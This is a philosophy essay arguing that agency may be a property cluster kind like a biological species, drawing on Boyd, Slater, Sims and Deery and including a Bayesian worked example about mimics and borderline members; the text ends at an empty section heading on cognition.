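# Agency as a Property Cluster Kind: Graded Membership and the Case of AI Systems

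## Natural kinds and why species do not need an essence

Philosophers use the word "agent" for a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A woman shopping for dinner is an agent, and a falling stone is not. Bacteria, ant colonies, companies and AI systems lie somewhere between, and people who agree on all the facts of such a case can still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Some of that disagreement comes from uncertainty about what sort of category agency is. It might be like gold, which has a sharp boundary that chemists discovered. It might be like "my belongings", a useful category that matches nothing in physics or biology. Or it might be like a biological species, which is real enough for zoologists and vets to rely on, although no single trait makes an animal a horse. The comparison with species rests on a theory of natural kinds.

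### What a natural kind is for

A natural kind is a category that supports reliable generalisations because of how the world is, and not only because of our interests. "Footwear under $100", a standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is not a natural kind because it reflects a shopper's budget and nothing of interest about the shoes. Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, gives the example of "objects currently in the trunk of my car". If the trunk holds a spare tyre, an umbrella and a bag of oranges, finding that the tyre and the umbrella are black gives you no reason to expect the oranges to be black.

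A chemist who finds that a pure sample of gold melts at 1,064 °C can expect the same of a pure gold ring that nobody has ever heated. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and the number of protons fixes the arrangement of the electrons, which accounts for the metal's colour, malleability and melting point. Nothing similar connects the things in a car boot, which are there because somebody put them there. Philosophers call a property or category *projectible* when we can rely on findings about observed cases for unobserved ones, as we can with gold but not with the contents of the boot.

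Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the problem back to John Locke, who granted that nature makes things alike but held that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd argues that this makes it hard for Locke to explain induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) in chemistry. If every sample of a substance so far has had a certain power because of its microscopic structure, we can expect the next sample to have that power only if we can expect it to have a similar structure. If we drew the boundary of the substance arbitrarily, we have no basis for expecting this, or even for a sensible guess. Anyone who wants to learn from experience therefore needs categories whose boundaries depend on something besides convenience. Ian Hacking, whom Boyd was answering, rejected the history. Hacking (1991),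 in *On Boyd*, dates the tradition of thinking about natural kinds to around 1800 and leaves Locke out of it, but this does not affect the argument about induction.

### The essence model

An obvious theory, given examples like gold, is that a kind is natural because its members share an essence, which is a property that all members have, that only members have, and that explains their other shared properties. For gold, that property is having 79 protons. Philosophers often express the first two requirements by calling an essence a necessary and sufficient condition for membership, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* does.

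The explanatory part of essentialism matters more. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, points out that essences explain why properties cluster. Gold's yellow colour, softness and melting point, for example, occur together because they have a common cause. If they occurred together by accident, it would be unsafe to infer one from the others. The essentialist can therefore explain why findings about gold carry over from one sample to another, and a rival theory has to explain this at least as well.

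Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, report a near consensus among philosophers of biology that species have no essence of the traditional kind. Species long seemed to have one because they are projectible, meaning that we can generalize from some members to others. A vet who has treated a hundred horses, for example, knows a great deal about the next one. If the near consensus is right, projectibility does not require a traditional essence.

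No feature defines horses the way having 79 protons defines gold. Having four legs does not, since a foal born with three is still a horse. Genomes also vary from horse to horse, and most foals carry a few mutations that neither parent had. Adding a proton to a gold atom turns it into mercury, but a horse with a new mutation is still an ordinary horse. DNA tests identify horses very reliably, but even a gene that every living horse shared would not define the species. Ingo Brigandt points out in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* that a feature all members of a species have today may change as the species evolves, so an organism's inner features can help biologists diagnose its species but cannot define it.

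Hybrids are another difficulty for essences. A mule gets about half its genes from its horse mother and half from its donkey father, so any inner property proposed as the horse essence must be either missing from an animal that is half horse or present in one that is half donkey. Species also begin gradually. Fifty million years ago the ancestors of horses were browsing animals about the size of a dog, with several toes on each foot. Each foal since then has resembled its mother about as closely as foals do now, so there was no generation in which a mother without the horse essence could have had a foal with it.

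Wilson and colleagues think that the usual objections to species essences, such as mutation and vague boundaries, miss the main problem. Their point is reasonable, because an essentialist might treat mutants as defective copies and accept a fuzzy border. The deeper problem, on their account, is that differing from one another is part of what it is to be members of a species. A physicist loses nothing by ignoring the differences between electrons, but a biologist who ignores the differences between tigers leaves out the material on which natural selection works. When a population runs out of variation in a trait, selection on that trait stops. So variation is not a departure from the true form of the tiger, and no universal inner property is left to serve as an essence.

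### Two ways of resisting

Michael Devitt is the best-known holdout. His argument, as Slater quotes it, starts from the fact that generalisations about a species (how many horns Indian rhinos have, for instance) are true in a law-like way. Something about the nature of the group must make them true, and Devitt takes this to be an inner, probably largely genetic, property: "Indeed, what else could it be?" In a later book Devitt (2023) also defends essences for individual organisms, partly intrinsic and partly historical. He is surely right that the generalisations need an explanation, and his critics ought to accept this. The weak point is the rhetorical question. It has force only as long as nobody can name another cause that would produce the same regularities, and Slater asks why there should be any single explanation for all clustering of properties. (He also notes that Devitt seems to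 leave open whether a cluster might itself count as an essence, in which case part of the quarrel is over a word.)

Another group accepts that species lack essences and concludes that they are not kinds at all. On this view, which goes back to Michael Ghiselin and David Hull in the 1970s, a species is one large individual scattered through space and time, and each horse is a part of it, much as a cell is a part of a body. Slater reports broad support for this view among biologists and philosophers, though he is sceptical himself. Wilson and colleagues object that the parts of a body touch and act on one another, while most horses never meet. They add that the view does not extend to other kinds in biology. Ecologists generalise about predators and molecular biologists about tRNA (the molecules that put amino acids in order when a cell builds a protein), but nobody thinks that all predators,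 or all agents, make up one individual. Biology therefore needs an account of kinds that have real generality but no essence.

### Boyd's account

Boyd developed an account of natural kinds without essences in a series of papers from the late 1980s on. He starts from gold, which is a useful category because a wide family of properties goes with it. We single out one of those properties, the atomic number, as the definition. Boyd asks whether, for some kinds, the whole family could serve as the definition instead. The correlations could then be imperfect, so that most members have most of the properties and few have all of them.

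A loose family of properties is not enough for a natural kind, because any list of features that someone finds interesting would then qualify. Boyd therefore adds that something must cause the properties to occur together. He calls such causes homeostatic mechanisms, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady, and he calls the result a homeostatic property cluster. These are called *sustaining mechanisms* and *cluster kinds* here. In a 1988 passage that de Canson quotes in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Boyd also allows the properties to favour one another directly, without a separate mechanism beneath them. For example, Wilson and colleagues note that animals that can interbreed come to have similar genes, and similar genes are part of what enables animals to interbreed.

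It follows that no property in the cluster is strictly necessary. Wilson and colleagues take this to an uncomfortable extreme with a kind that has ten typical properties, *a* to *j*. One individual has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. They share none of the ten properties, yet both may belong to the kind, while an individual with *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, which has something in common with each of them, may not belong. This would be absurd if membership were a matter of counting properties, so one has to look at the causes instead. Some absences matter little, while others are signs that a mechanism has failed and that many other properties will be missing too. Only investigation of the particular case can show which is which. This makes the theory less tidy than essentialism, and it leaves a cluster theorist who cannot say anything about the mechanisms with very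 little to go on in hard cases.

Boyd holds that when several properties are absent or a mechanism is not working, there may be no correct answer to whether a thing belongs to the kind, even when all the facts are known. He regards this as a strength. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, and a definition that drew a precise line through those populations would be less accurate because it would hide the process biologists are trying to describe.

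Boyd holds that a cluster term belongs in science because of its role in induction and explanation. In *Homeostasis, species, and higher taxa* (1999) he described the theory of natural kinds as a theory of how classification contributes to projectible hypotheses. He had already concluded in the 1991 paper that a kind can be partly natural and partly conventional. The more we want to infer with a term, the more its definition must depend on facts about the world. The definition of "gene" should contain almost nothing conventional, because biologists use the term to predict and explain, while the definition of "fish fork" can be as arbitrary as we like. "Legally married in New York State" is in between, since it involves both consent, which is a real psychological matter, and the proper ordination of clergy, which is largely a matter of rules.

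Boyd's account need not cover every natural kind, so gold can still have an essence. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that clusters explain how some natural kinds hold together but do not define what a natural kind is. Slater doubts that the causes that hold a cluster together always have to be mechanisms.

### The horse, with its hybrids

De Canson uses the horse as an example of a kind with no fixed list of required traits. Horses typically have four legs and three gaits, eat plants, live in complex social groups and are prey for other animals. Some horses have fewer legs, and many Icelandic horses have a fourth gait, the tölt. Yet the traits tend to occur together, and Wilson and colleagues name several causes that keep them together in a species.

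Shared descent is the most obvious reason that a species' properties occur together. Horses pass on the genes for hooves, grazing teeth and herd behaviour to their offspring. Descent explains so much that some philosophers treat it as the one property behind all the others, a view close to essentialism but based on history instead of inner structure. But descent is a relation to other animals, so no one could find it by examining a single horse.

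Interbreeding keeps family lines from drifting apart, which descent alone would not do. It allows a useful new gene that arises in one herd to spread to the rest, and genes that combine badly with the common ones tend to disappear. Ruth Millikan explains in *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) that this happens because each generation reshuffles the genes, so a gene can persist only if it works alongside a great variety of others. She adds that generalisations about a species have exceptions because the gene pool is varied and the animals grow up in different environments, not because genes are copied poorly.

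Common development limits what can vary. All horse embryos grow in much the same way, so a mutation may lengthen a leg but will not produce a wing. Selection then acts on the remaining variation. Wild horses faced similar predators and tough grass, and the slow ones and those with poor teeth left fewer foals. On farms, breeders now do much of the selecting, and they have pushed draught horses and racehorses in opposite directions on size and speed. These traits are now among those that differ most between horses, as one would expect if selection had been helping to keep horses alike.

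A mule has nearly all the visible traits of a horse but shares only some of the mechanisms that keep those traits together. It has 63 chromosomes, between the horse's 64 and the donkey's 62. It descends from horses on only one side, and its development draws on both parents' genes. Because it is almost always sterile, its genes almost never return to the horse population. Biologists therefore have good reason to leave mules out of the species, but also to expect that much of what vets know about horses, apart from how to breed them, will hold for mules.

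Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Mongolian steppe, is harder to classify. It has 66 chromosomes, its build differs from that of domestic horses, and its line separated from theirs long before anyone tamed a horse. But the two kinds of horse can produce fertile foals. Some taxonomists list it as its own species and others as a subspecies, though they agree about the chromosomes and the foals. The two share development and old common descent, and they can interbreed but rarely have. Further research could tell us more about each of these without settling the label, and on Boyd's view there may be no further fact to find.

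The mix of causes also differs between species. Asexual organisms do not interbreed, but biologists still sort them into species by descent, way of life and shared form. Researchers have to study each species to find out which mechanism matters most, and philosophers disagree about whether two things must share a mechanism to belong to the same kind.

### Why this is not family resemblance

Boyd's clusters, whose members have most of the listed properties though none is necessary, often remind people of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games. Chess, football and patience have no feature in common that makes them all games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. The similarity to Boyd's clusters is only in the form of the list. No process makes competition, rules and amusement occur together, and someone who has studied twenty games in which players compete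 has learned little about whether the next will have opponents, since it may be a game like patience, which has none.

Hacking welcomed Boyd's theory as the best recent contribution to the subject, but objected that Boyd treated "property cluster" and "family resemblance" as nearly the same idea, even though Wittgenstein had deliberately contrasted family resemblance words with words for things like biological species. Hacking conjectured that social factors determine which objects a great many family resemblance words apply to. Boyd claimed only that many property clusters have an underlying cause, and that these are the ones that should be called natural kinds.

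Buckner defines a cluster kind as the largest class of things in which a good number of scientifically interesting properties occur together because of at least one shared causal mechanism. A list of typical properties is not enough to identify one. We can write such a list for agents as easily as for horses or games, and the list alone would not show whether the word "agent" is more like "horse" or "game".

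## How blurred membership can support reliable generalisations

A generalisation about a cluster kind can be reliable without applying equally well to everything near the kind's edge. This matters because Boyd accepts that for some things there is no correct answer about whether they belong to such a kind, which can seem to undermine the use he wants to make of these kinds. If nobody can say exactly which systems are agents, a generalisation about agents seems to have no definite subject. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, discuss the related worry that theorists end up deciding for themselves where an indeterminate cluster stops. Simple arithmetic shows how generalisations can be reliable despite blurred membership, but the several things people mean by "degree" need to be distinguished first.

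### Three things called "degree"

A thing may have more or fewer of a kind's typical properties. A foal born with three legs, for example, lacks one that other foals have. A thing may also have each property more or less strongly. An old mare still runs, grazes and keeps up with the herd, but feebly. Finally, the mechanism that sustains these properties may operate more or less fully in a thing, which is a difference in causes rather than in visible traits.

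How many of a kind's properties something has, and how strongly, may not match how many of the mechanisms behind them it has. A day-old foal has hardly any teeth, lives on milk and cannot breed, so it has few of an adult horse's properties and has some of them only weakly. Yet it has a horse's full descent and course of development, and a vet can predict fairly well what it will be like in three years. A mule has nearly all the properties of an adult horse and has them strongly, but it has only some of the mechanisms behind them. Anyone who simply counts properties will rank the mule as a better example of a horse than the foal.

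The same goes for agents. A newborn baby pursues few goals, and only weakly, but the processes that will give her more are already at work. A thermostat pursues its one goal more reliably than any baby does, but it has no process that will give it another.

The degree to which something belongs to a kind is also different from how natural the kind is. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifies a kind's naturalness solely with how projectible it is. On that view "horse" can be a highly natural kind even though mules are only doubtful members of it. Degree of membership is different, too, from our confidence about membership. A vet who thinks there is a 24% chance that a cow has an infection does not think that the cow is 24% infected.

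### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a sustaining mechanism operates in half of the things in a population and is absent from the other half. Each of five traits occurs with probability 0.9 in things with the mechanism and 0.2 in things without it. Within each half the traits are independent, so once we know whether a thing has the mechanism, finding one trait gives no further information about the others. None of the traits is necessary, and about 41% of the things with the mechanism lack at least one.

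An investigator checks four traits to predict the fifth. Using Bayes' rule, she starts with the odds that the mechanism operates and multiplies them by how much likelier each finding is with the mechanism than without it. Each trait that is present multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each trait that is absent multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth.

Suppose she finds three of the four traits she checks. The odds that the mechanism operates start at 1 to 1. Each trait she finds multiplies them by 4.5, and the absent one divides them by 8, so they become 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 11.4 to 1, a probability of 0.92. The probability of the fifth trait is then 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 0.84. The other cases work the same way.

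| Traits present, of four checked | Chance that the mechanism operates | Chance of the fifth trait | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 0 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 20% |

Before checking any traits, the investigator could give the fifth only a 0.55 chance of being present. Finding all four others raises this to 0.90, the maximum, because one in ten things with the mechanism lacks the fifth trait. Finding exactly two of the four gives a poor prediction, but only a tenth of the population has exactly two. An investigator who predicts the fifth trait whenever at least three of the other four are present will be right about 88% of the time, however these middle cases are classified. If there were no mechanism, and each trait occurred independently in 55% of things, finding the other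 four would leave the chance of the fifth at 0.55.

This comes close to what Slater calls cliquish stability. A cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T has it if having some of them reliably, though imperfectly, indicates having the rest. In the example, an investigator who has found three traits and not yet looked for the others can expect each of them with probability 0.89, and both with probability 0.80. Slater compares such a cluster to a clique of friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. He distinguishes this stability from a thing's tendency to keep its properties. The friends may all leave in ten minutes, and a protein may lose its characteristic shape when it gets too hot, but the friends are still a clique, and so are the protein's properties.

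For Slater, how tight the clique must be depends on the science. He conjectures that fields such as physics need few properties that go together almost perfectly, while biologists work with more properties that go together less reliably. Bayes' rule uses only the proportions in which the traits occur together, not the reason they do, so the arithmetic does not favour Boyd's emphasis on mechanisms over Slater's emphasis on stability.

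The first few checks provide most of the evidence in this calculation. If every trait the investigator checks is present, her estimate for the fifth rises from 0.55 to 0.77, then 0.87, 0.89 and 0.90, so the fourth check hardly matters. Martínez, in *Synergic Kinds*, points out that information theorists call this redundancy, meaning that once we have seen some members of a cluster that often occurs together, we learn comparatively little from the others. He thinks philosophers have made too much of it. On his view, properties can form a natural group without often occurring together, and scientists increasingly pick out groups that are not redundant. A light with a switch at each end of a staircase illustrates this, because we need to know the positions of both switches to learn anything about whether the light is on. If Martínez is right, the example does not cover some natural kinds, and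 anyone who applies it to agency has to show that the traits of agents tend to occur together.

### When the mechanism itself comes in degrees

So far the mechanism either operates or does not, and the figure of 0.24 in the middle of the table measures uncertainty about which. Boyd's hard cases are harder because the mechanism can be partly present even when the facts are known. A mule, for example, has half the usual horse ancestry.

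Suppose we add such cases to the example, so that a third of the population has the mechanism, a third lacks it, and a third has it at half strength, with each trait occurring in this last group with probability 0.55. The chance of the fifth trait is then about 0.86 after finding four of the others, 0.70 after three, 0.49 after two, 0.32 after one and 0.23 after none. The chance now falls more gradually, instead of dropping suddenly from 0.84 with three traits to 0.37 with two. But blurred membership in this sense also makes the generalisation weaken sooner, and finding three traits out of four is no longer nearly as good as finding all four.

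Blurred membership also leaves some predictions weak however much anyone learns. If the investigator knows that a thing has the mechanism at half strength, the chance that it has the fifth trait is 0.55, whether she has found four of the others or none. Further checks would not improve her prediction, because there is no hidden fact to find. This seems to be the right way to understand Boyd's claim that all the facts may fail to settle a borderline case.

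### Mimics

Wasps have yellow and black bands and can sting. Many hoverflies have similar bands but cannot sting. This resemblance, called Batesian mimicry, protects them because predators that avoid wasps often leave hoverflies alone too. It evolved because, over many generations, predators ate more of the flies that looked less like wasps. This process acts only on how the fly looks to a predator, so it does not produce a sting. It is therefore a mistake to think of a hoverfly as a borderline wasp, even though the two share several properties. The hoverfly has those properties for a different reason, which does not also give it the wasp's other properties.

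Suppose the mechanism operates in 50% of the invented population, 40% are ordinary things without it, and the remaining 10% are mimics, which always show the first four traits and have the fifth with probability 0.2. The investigator finds the first four traits in one thing. Things that have the mechanism and show all four make up 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.328, of the whole population. Ordinary things without the mechanism add less than 0.001, and mimics add 0.1. The chance that the mechanism operates in the thing she is examining is therefore 0.328 out of 0.429, or about 0.77, and the chance that it has the fifth trait falls from 0.90 to about 0.74. If she knows it is a mimic, the chance of the fifth trait is 0.2, and finding the first four does not change that.

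Mimics are only one in ten of the population but almost one in four of the things with all four traits. A thing with three of the four traits cannot be a mimic, since mimics always show all four, and its chance of having the fifth is 0.85. It is therefore more likely to have the fifth trait than a thing with all four. Checking more traits of the sort that mimics copy does not help. If there were ten such traits and the investigator found them all, the chance of the remaining trait would be only 0.64, because a genuine member quite often lacks one of the ten and a mimic never does. She would do better to look for a trait that mimics do not copy, or to find out what produced the traits they do copy. The charge that AI systems only imitate agents is, in these terms, a claim about what produced their agent-like traits.

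Real mimics are less perfect than the invented ones. *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds* (Popular Science, 2025) reports that biologists generally regard the hoverfly *Chrysotoxum arcuatum* as an accurate copy of the common wasp and *Syrphus ribesii* as a looser one. Taylor and colleagues tested how accurate a copy needs to be, using 3D-printed models that ranged in appearance from harmless insects to wasps. According to Nature Asia (2025), birds could detect subtle differences between the harmful insects and their mimics, while other predators, including jumping spiders and praying mantises, were easier to fool. The researchers think this may help to explain why inaccurate mimics survive. The predator and what it checks therefore affect whether a mimic passes as a member, but not whether it has a sting.

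Male wasps cannot sting either, because a wasp's sting is a modified egg-laying organ. A bird that only needs to know whether an insect will hurt it could treat male wasps and hoverflies alike. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to know about the insect's nest, sisters or offspring, because the male has a wasp's descent and development and lacks one of the properties that usually go with them.

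### Where the example stops working

The male wasp also breaks the example's assumption that traits are independent among wasps, since his missing sting comes with longer antennae and other male features. Biologists call species whose members come in distinct forms like this *polymorphic*. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* offers a version of Boyd's account meant to handle such species, in which properties cluster according to how much information they carry about one another.

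Whether traits are independent matters most at the edge of a kind. Suppose the investigator finds two traits present and two absent, which normally gives the fifth a 0.37 chance of being present. If one absence explains the other, as when a foal missing a leg also lacks a hoof, she should count them once, and the chance rises to 0.70. If instead the two traits she found are one trait described twice, the chance falls to 0.25. Double counting hardly matters at the core, where four traits that amount to three still give 0.89. Anyone who decides a borderline case with a checklist should therefore ask how many separate things its items measure.

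The example also assumes even starting odds. If the mechanism operates in only one thing in a hundred, something with all four traits still has a fairly high chance, 0.76, of having the fifth, but something with three of the four has a chance of only 0.27, compared with 0.84 in the original example. Having three of the four traits is therefore good evidence of membership when members are common, but more likely to be a coincidence when they are rare.

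The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 may also hold only in some places or for a limited time. Slater describes a thermostat that keeps his guest room at a steady temperature, but only while it has power. He also mentions cells whose typical properties stay together in the body but might not in a laboratory dish. When natural selection favours both the largest and the smallest beaks in a population of birds, it gradually pulls the species apart, but an ecologist who studies the birds for a few seasons can still rely on what they have in common.

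Slater borrows an example of this from Marc Lange, a philosopher of science. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American descent have blood group O or A, because the small band that crossed from Siberia happened to include nobody with the gene for group B. Had the winter been slightly different twelve thousand years ago, someone with that gene might have made the crossing, and the generalisation would not hold. An emergency doctor can still rely on it, because nothing she could do, and nothing likely to happen to her patient, would make it false.

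Finally, an investigator can estimate the 0.9 and the 0.2 only by studying things in which she already knows whether the mechanism operates. Vets have many such horses to study. For a new sort of thing there may be no such cases, and using the figures from a familiar sort assumes that the same mechanism operates in both.

### Cut-offs that nobody discovered

Even when there is no fact about whether something belongs to a kind, someone may have to decide whether to treat it as a member. Voting laws set an age of eighteen although maturity doesn't begin at a fixed age, and judging each person individually would probably work worse.

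Suppose that, in the version of the invented example where the mechanism is either on or off, an official needs a rule for deciding from the four traits what counts as a member. Requiring at least three traits excludes about 5% of the things with the mechanism and wrongly admits about 3% of those without it. Requiring at least two excludes fewer than 1% but wrongly admits 18%. The better rule is the one whose mistakes do less harm, which depends on what the official is doing. The facts still limit the choice, because requiring only one trait would wrongly admit 59% of the things without the mechanism, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which that would be sensible.

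People have defended a line of this sort in the case of death. *Dealing with the changeable and blurry edges of living things* argues that living systems are a cluster kind with vague boundaries, whose members need not have every property. If so, it would be unsurprising if the end of life were vague too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* devotes a section to the idea that death is a cluster concept with no classical definition. Winston Chiong, a neurologist and bioethicist, developed a version of this idea. According to Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021), in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, he suggests that there may be no one feature that makes all dead things dead. For him, life involves a cluster of properties: consciousness, vital functions that the body maintains by itself, responsiveness to the environment, coordination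 among the body's systems, resistance to decay, and the capacities to reproduce and grow. Consciousness is central enough to suffice for life on its own, while one or two of the outlying properties may not be enough. When a patient has lost some of these properties and kept others, Chiong would allow an artificial cut-off, which he describes as sharpening the distinction.

Brain death makes this urgent. In brain death, all brain function has irreversibly stopped while a ventilator keeps oxygen reaching the body. Doctors and courts treat such patients as dead, and surgeons may then remove their organs for transplant. Joffe and colleagues reject Chiong's account, partly because they think the cluster is "not much of a cluster". They find only two properties in it, consciousness and the integrated working of the organism, and place everything else on the list under integration. If they are right,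 adding up the items would count integration several times, which is the problem of independence again.

They also object that Chiong has no clear way to tell sharpening a boundary from revising it, and that someone might set the cut-off to make organs easier to obtain. By their account, Chiong concedes that when we rely on intuition, it is hard to be sure we are following distinctions in the world and not our own values.

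The objection about sharpening seems to me the stronger of the two, but it applies only to particular uses of cut-offs. A cut-off sharpens a category when it decides cases that were open beforehand, and revises it when it overturns cases that were already clear. Joffe and colleagues think that a brain-dead patient was already clearly a living organism with a terrible injury, so a rule that counts the patient as dead changes what "dead" means. They cite patients who digested food, healed wounds, fought infections and went through puberty after the diagnosis, and one boy whose body survived for twenty years. Chiong can reply that the patient has lost the central property, consciousness, and cannot breathe unaided, which is enough to put the case in the blurred region. No cut-off can resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether the case was open in the first place. To serve the same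 practical purpose, Joffe and colleagues would instead stop requiring that donors of vital organs be dead, and change the rules on consent and the laws on killing to match.

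## The case that agency is a cluster kind

Chiong and his critics disagree about where life ends, but both assume that living things have much in common. This is harder to assume about agents. A shopper, a bacterium and a company are very different, and perhaps people call them all agents only because it is convenient to talk as if each wanted something. Anyone who thinks that agency is a cluster kind has to show that "agency" refers to something in the world, and that what it refers to is a family of properties with a cause that holds them together.

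### Discovering what an agent is

Philosophers of action have usually tried to define their terms. On Donald Davidson's causal theory, for example, an action is a bodily movement that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. The theory needs the phrase "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope. The thought unnerves him, he loosens his grip, and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Philosophers have spent decades trying to say what "the right way" is and testing each proposal against stranger cases.

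Sims (2018), in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, thinks that "action" should not be treated this way. He argues that the concept AGENT refers directly, an idea Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s with words like "water". Before anyone had heard of hydrogen, many people believed water was an element. If "water" had meant whatever fitted their beliefs, it would have referred to nothing. Instead it referred to the stuff in the rivers, and chemists later discovered what that stuff was. If AGENT works the same way, we have to learn what agents are from the people who study them, and a philosopher's feeling that the climber did not act would carry little weight.

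One premise of the argument is that we first deal with agents through an automatic mechanism in the brain, which needs a "proto-concept", a simple forerunner of the concept AGENT that refers directly. The other is that the adult concept refers to the same things as this proto-concept. Together they imply that the adult concept also refers directly.

The evidence about the proto-concept comes from infants. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review experiments that rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events that go against their expectations. In a task that György Gergely and Gergely Csibra devised, infants between six and twelve months old watch an agent go around or over an obstacle to reach a target. The experimenters then remove the obstacle. Infants look longer if the agent still makes the detour than if it goes straight to the target, although they have just seen the detour many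 times. They seem to expect the agent to reach its goal efficiently. In some versions the agent is only a circle on a screen.

Infants also respond to objects that react to them. In an experiment by Susan Johnson and colleagues, a furry object with no face beeped and flashed whenever a twelve-month-old babbled or moved. When the object later turned, the infants followed its "gaze", but infants did not do this if it had beeped at random.

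A six-month-old has no definition of an agent. If she nonetheless sorts things into those that have goals and those that don't, she must have some way of representing the first group without describing it. Sims also thinks this sorting may not require her to attribute a mental picture of the goal to anyone. He cites neuroscientists who find that the brain codes bodily movements as goal-directed from the start, so she may be able to see a reach as a reach for something without any notion of what is going on in the other person's mind.

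How much this evidence supports the premise depends on whether infants use the same mechanism when an object responds to them as when they watch it respond to somebody else. Beier and Carey (2013) point out that psychologists have commonly assumed they do, and give reasons to doubt it. If there are two mechanisms, there may be two proto-concepts. The premise could still be true if both refer to the same things, but somebody would have to show that they do.

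The mechanism also makes mistakes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly everyone described a bully, a victim and a chase. Sims grants that the mechanism may have evolved to over-attribute agency, but holds that its correct attributions can still fix what the concept refers to. He adds that viewers are not entirely wrong, since an agent made the film. This is a fair reply, but calling it a mistake to attribute agency to the triangles assumes that the correct cases share something besides setting off the mechanism. Sims's argument therefore assumes that there is a kind for the concept to refer to, and cannot also be evidence for it.

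Sims argues by elimination that the infant's concept and the adult's are continuous. He considers three ways in which the two could be related, and concludes that the adult's concept takes its reference from the infant's. People often borrow reference from one another. Someone who knows nothing about astronomy, for example, can refer to Mars by picking up the name from others. Sims sees no reason why one system in a mind could not borrow reference from another in the same way.

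Steward had already argued for much of this in *Animal Agency*. She holds that we shouldn't settle what an agent is by choosing among definitions, and that children have a basic concept of agency before they have concepts of belief or desire. She also argues that the adult concept still makes sense without reference to beliefs and desires. If she is right, children learn more about agents as they grow up, rather than replacing one concept with another. A philosopher who thinks that only beings who act for reasons are agents would reply that the child's concept covers far more than the adult's. An argument by elimination has trouble answering this reply, because the concept might narrow with age while the word remains recognisably the same.

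Even if both premises are true, they do not make agency a cluster kind. "Gold" refers directly, but gold has an essence, and "jade" turned out to refer to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Sims calls Boyd's account attractive in a footnote, but a theorist who thinks that agency has one defining property could accept everything Sims says about reference. If Sims is right, he establishes that his dispute with that theorist is about facts.

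Our own sense of what agents are like is also a poor guide to what agency is. Nichols (2017), in *The essence of mentalistic agents*, argues that we do not tie the concept of an agent with a mind to any particular traits, and that we think of such agents as having a hidden essence. But people tend to think of animals in the same way, and, as we have seen, species have no such essence.

### Free actions and their paradigm cases

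Deery (2018), in *Free actions as a natural kind*, builds on Sims's view of agents to argue that free actions are a homeostatic property cluster. He starts from paradigm cases instead of a definition. These are clear examples, such as a person thinking over a job offer and deciding to take it. On his account, an action is free if it has enough of the features these cases share, and those features are related in the right ways to each other and to the world. This approach allows us to learn about the kind from clear cases before considering borderline ones.

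Deery can't choose his examples by describing free action, because he would then be back to defining it, which he says the cluster view rules out. Following the philosopher Thomas Reydon, he uses a looser constraint and chooses behaviours that seem to be examples of the most sophisticated goal-directed agency that humans typically exercise, often where we hold people responsible. We can use this constraint to find examples without saying what makes an action free, much as a prospector can look for gold by searching for yellow metal in a stream. Some of the examples may turn out not to belong, just as some of the yellow metal may be pyrite.

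Deery illustrates goal-directedness with an example from William James. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you put a card in between, they press against it and stay there for ever. Romeo wants Juliet much as the filings "want" the magnet, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Deery calls this capacity to reach the same end by different routes *equifinality*. It can be stronger or weaker, and Deery and Eddy Nahmias have explained its strength by how reliably the agent, given what its thinking has settled on, reaches the goal when other things change. Deery also notes evidence that plants and bacteria are more strongly equifinal than biologists used to think.

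An old objection to treating free action as a natural kind starts from Putnam's example of discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought we should then say that cats are robots, not that there had never been any cats. If "free action" works like "cat", then discovering that Martians secretly control everything we do would show that free actions are movements controlled by Martians. But most people would say instead that we had never acted freely. Deery, in *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, calls this the central obstacle to a view like his and thinks the cluster account overcomes it.

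A cluster theorist could answer that the paradigm cases only point to the kind, and that belonging to it depends on having capacities that work together in the right way. If the Martians move our arms directly, our weighing of reasons has no effect on what we do, and the paradigm cases lack the features we thought they had. If the Martians act through our weighing of reasons, the verdict is much less obvious. Deery points out that philosophers still argue about whether people can act freely under covert manipulation that works through their own capacities to deliberate about and endorse what they do.

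In *Naturally Free Action*, Deery (2021) adds that the experience of deciding helps to fix what "free" refers to, and that this experience is typically accurate even if determinism is true. He concludes that free will exists. He says he can reach this conclusion without directly settling whether free will is compatible with determinism, though his view favours compatibility. He acknowledges that other philosophers have challenged this sort of inference from a word's reference to what exists.

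His way of choosing examples works less well for agency in general than for free action, where nobody objects if all the examples are human. If the clearest examples of agents are people and animals, the list of shared properties will include having cells, eating and dying, even though some of these may have nothing to do with agency. The choice of examples can therefore determine whether machines look like agents before anyone has examined a machine.

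### A worked example: cognition

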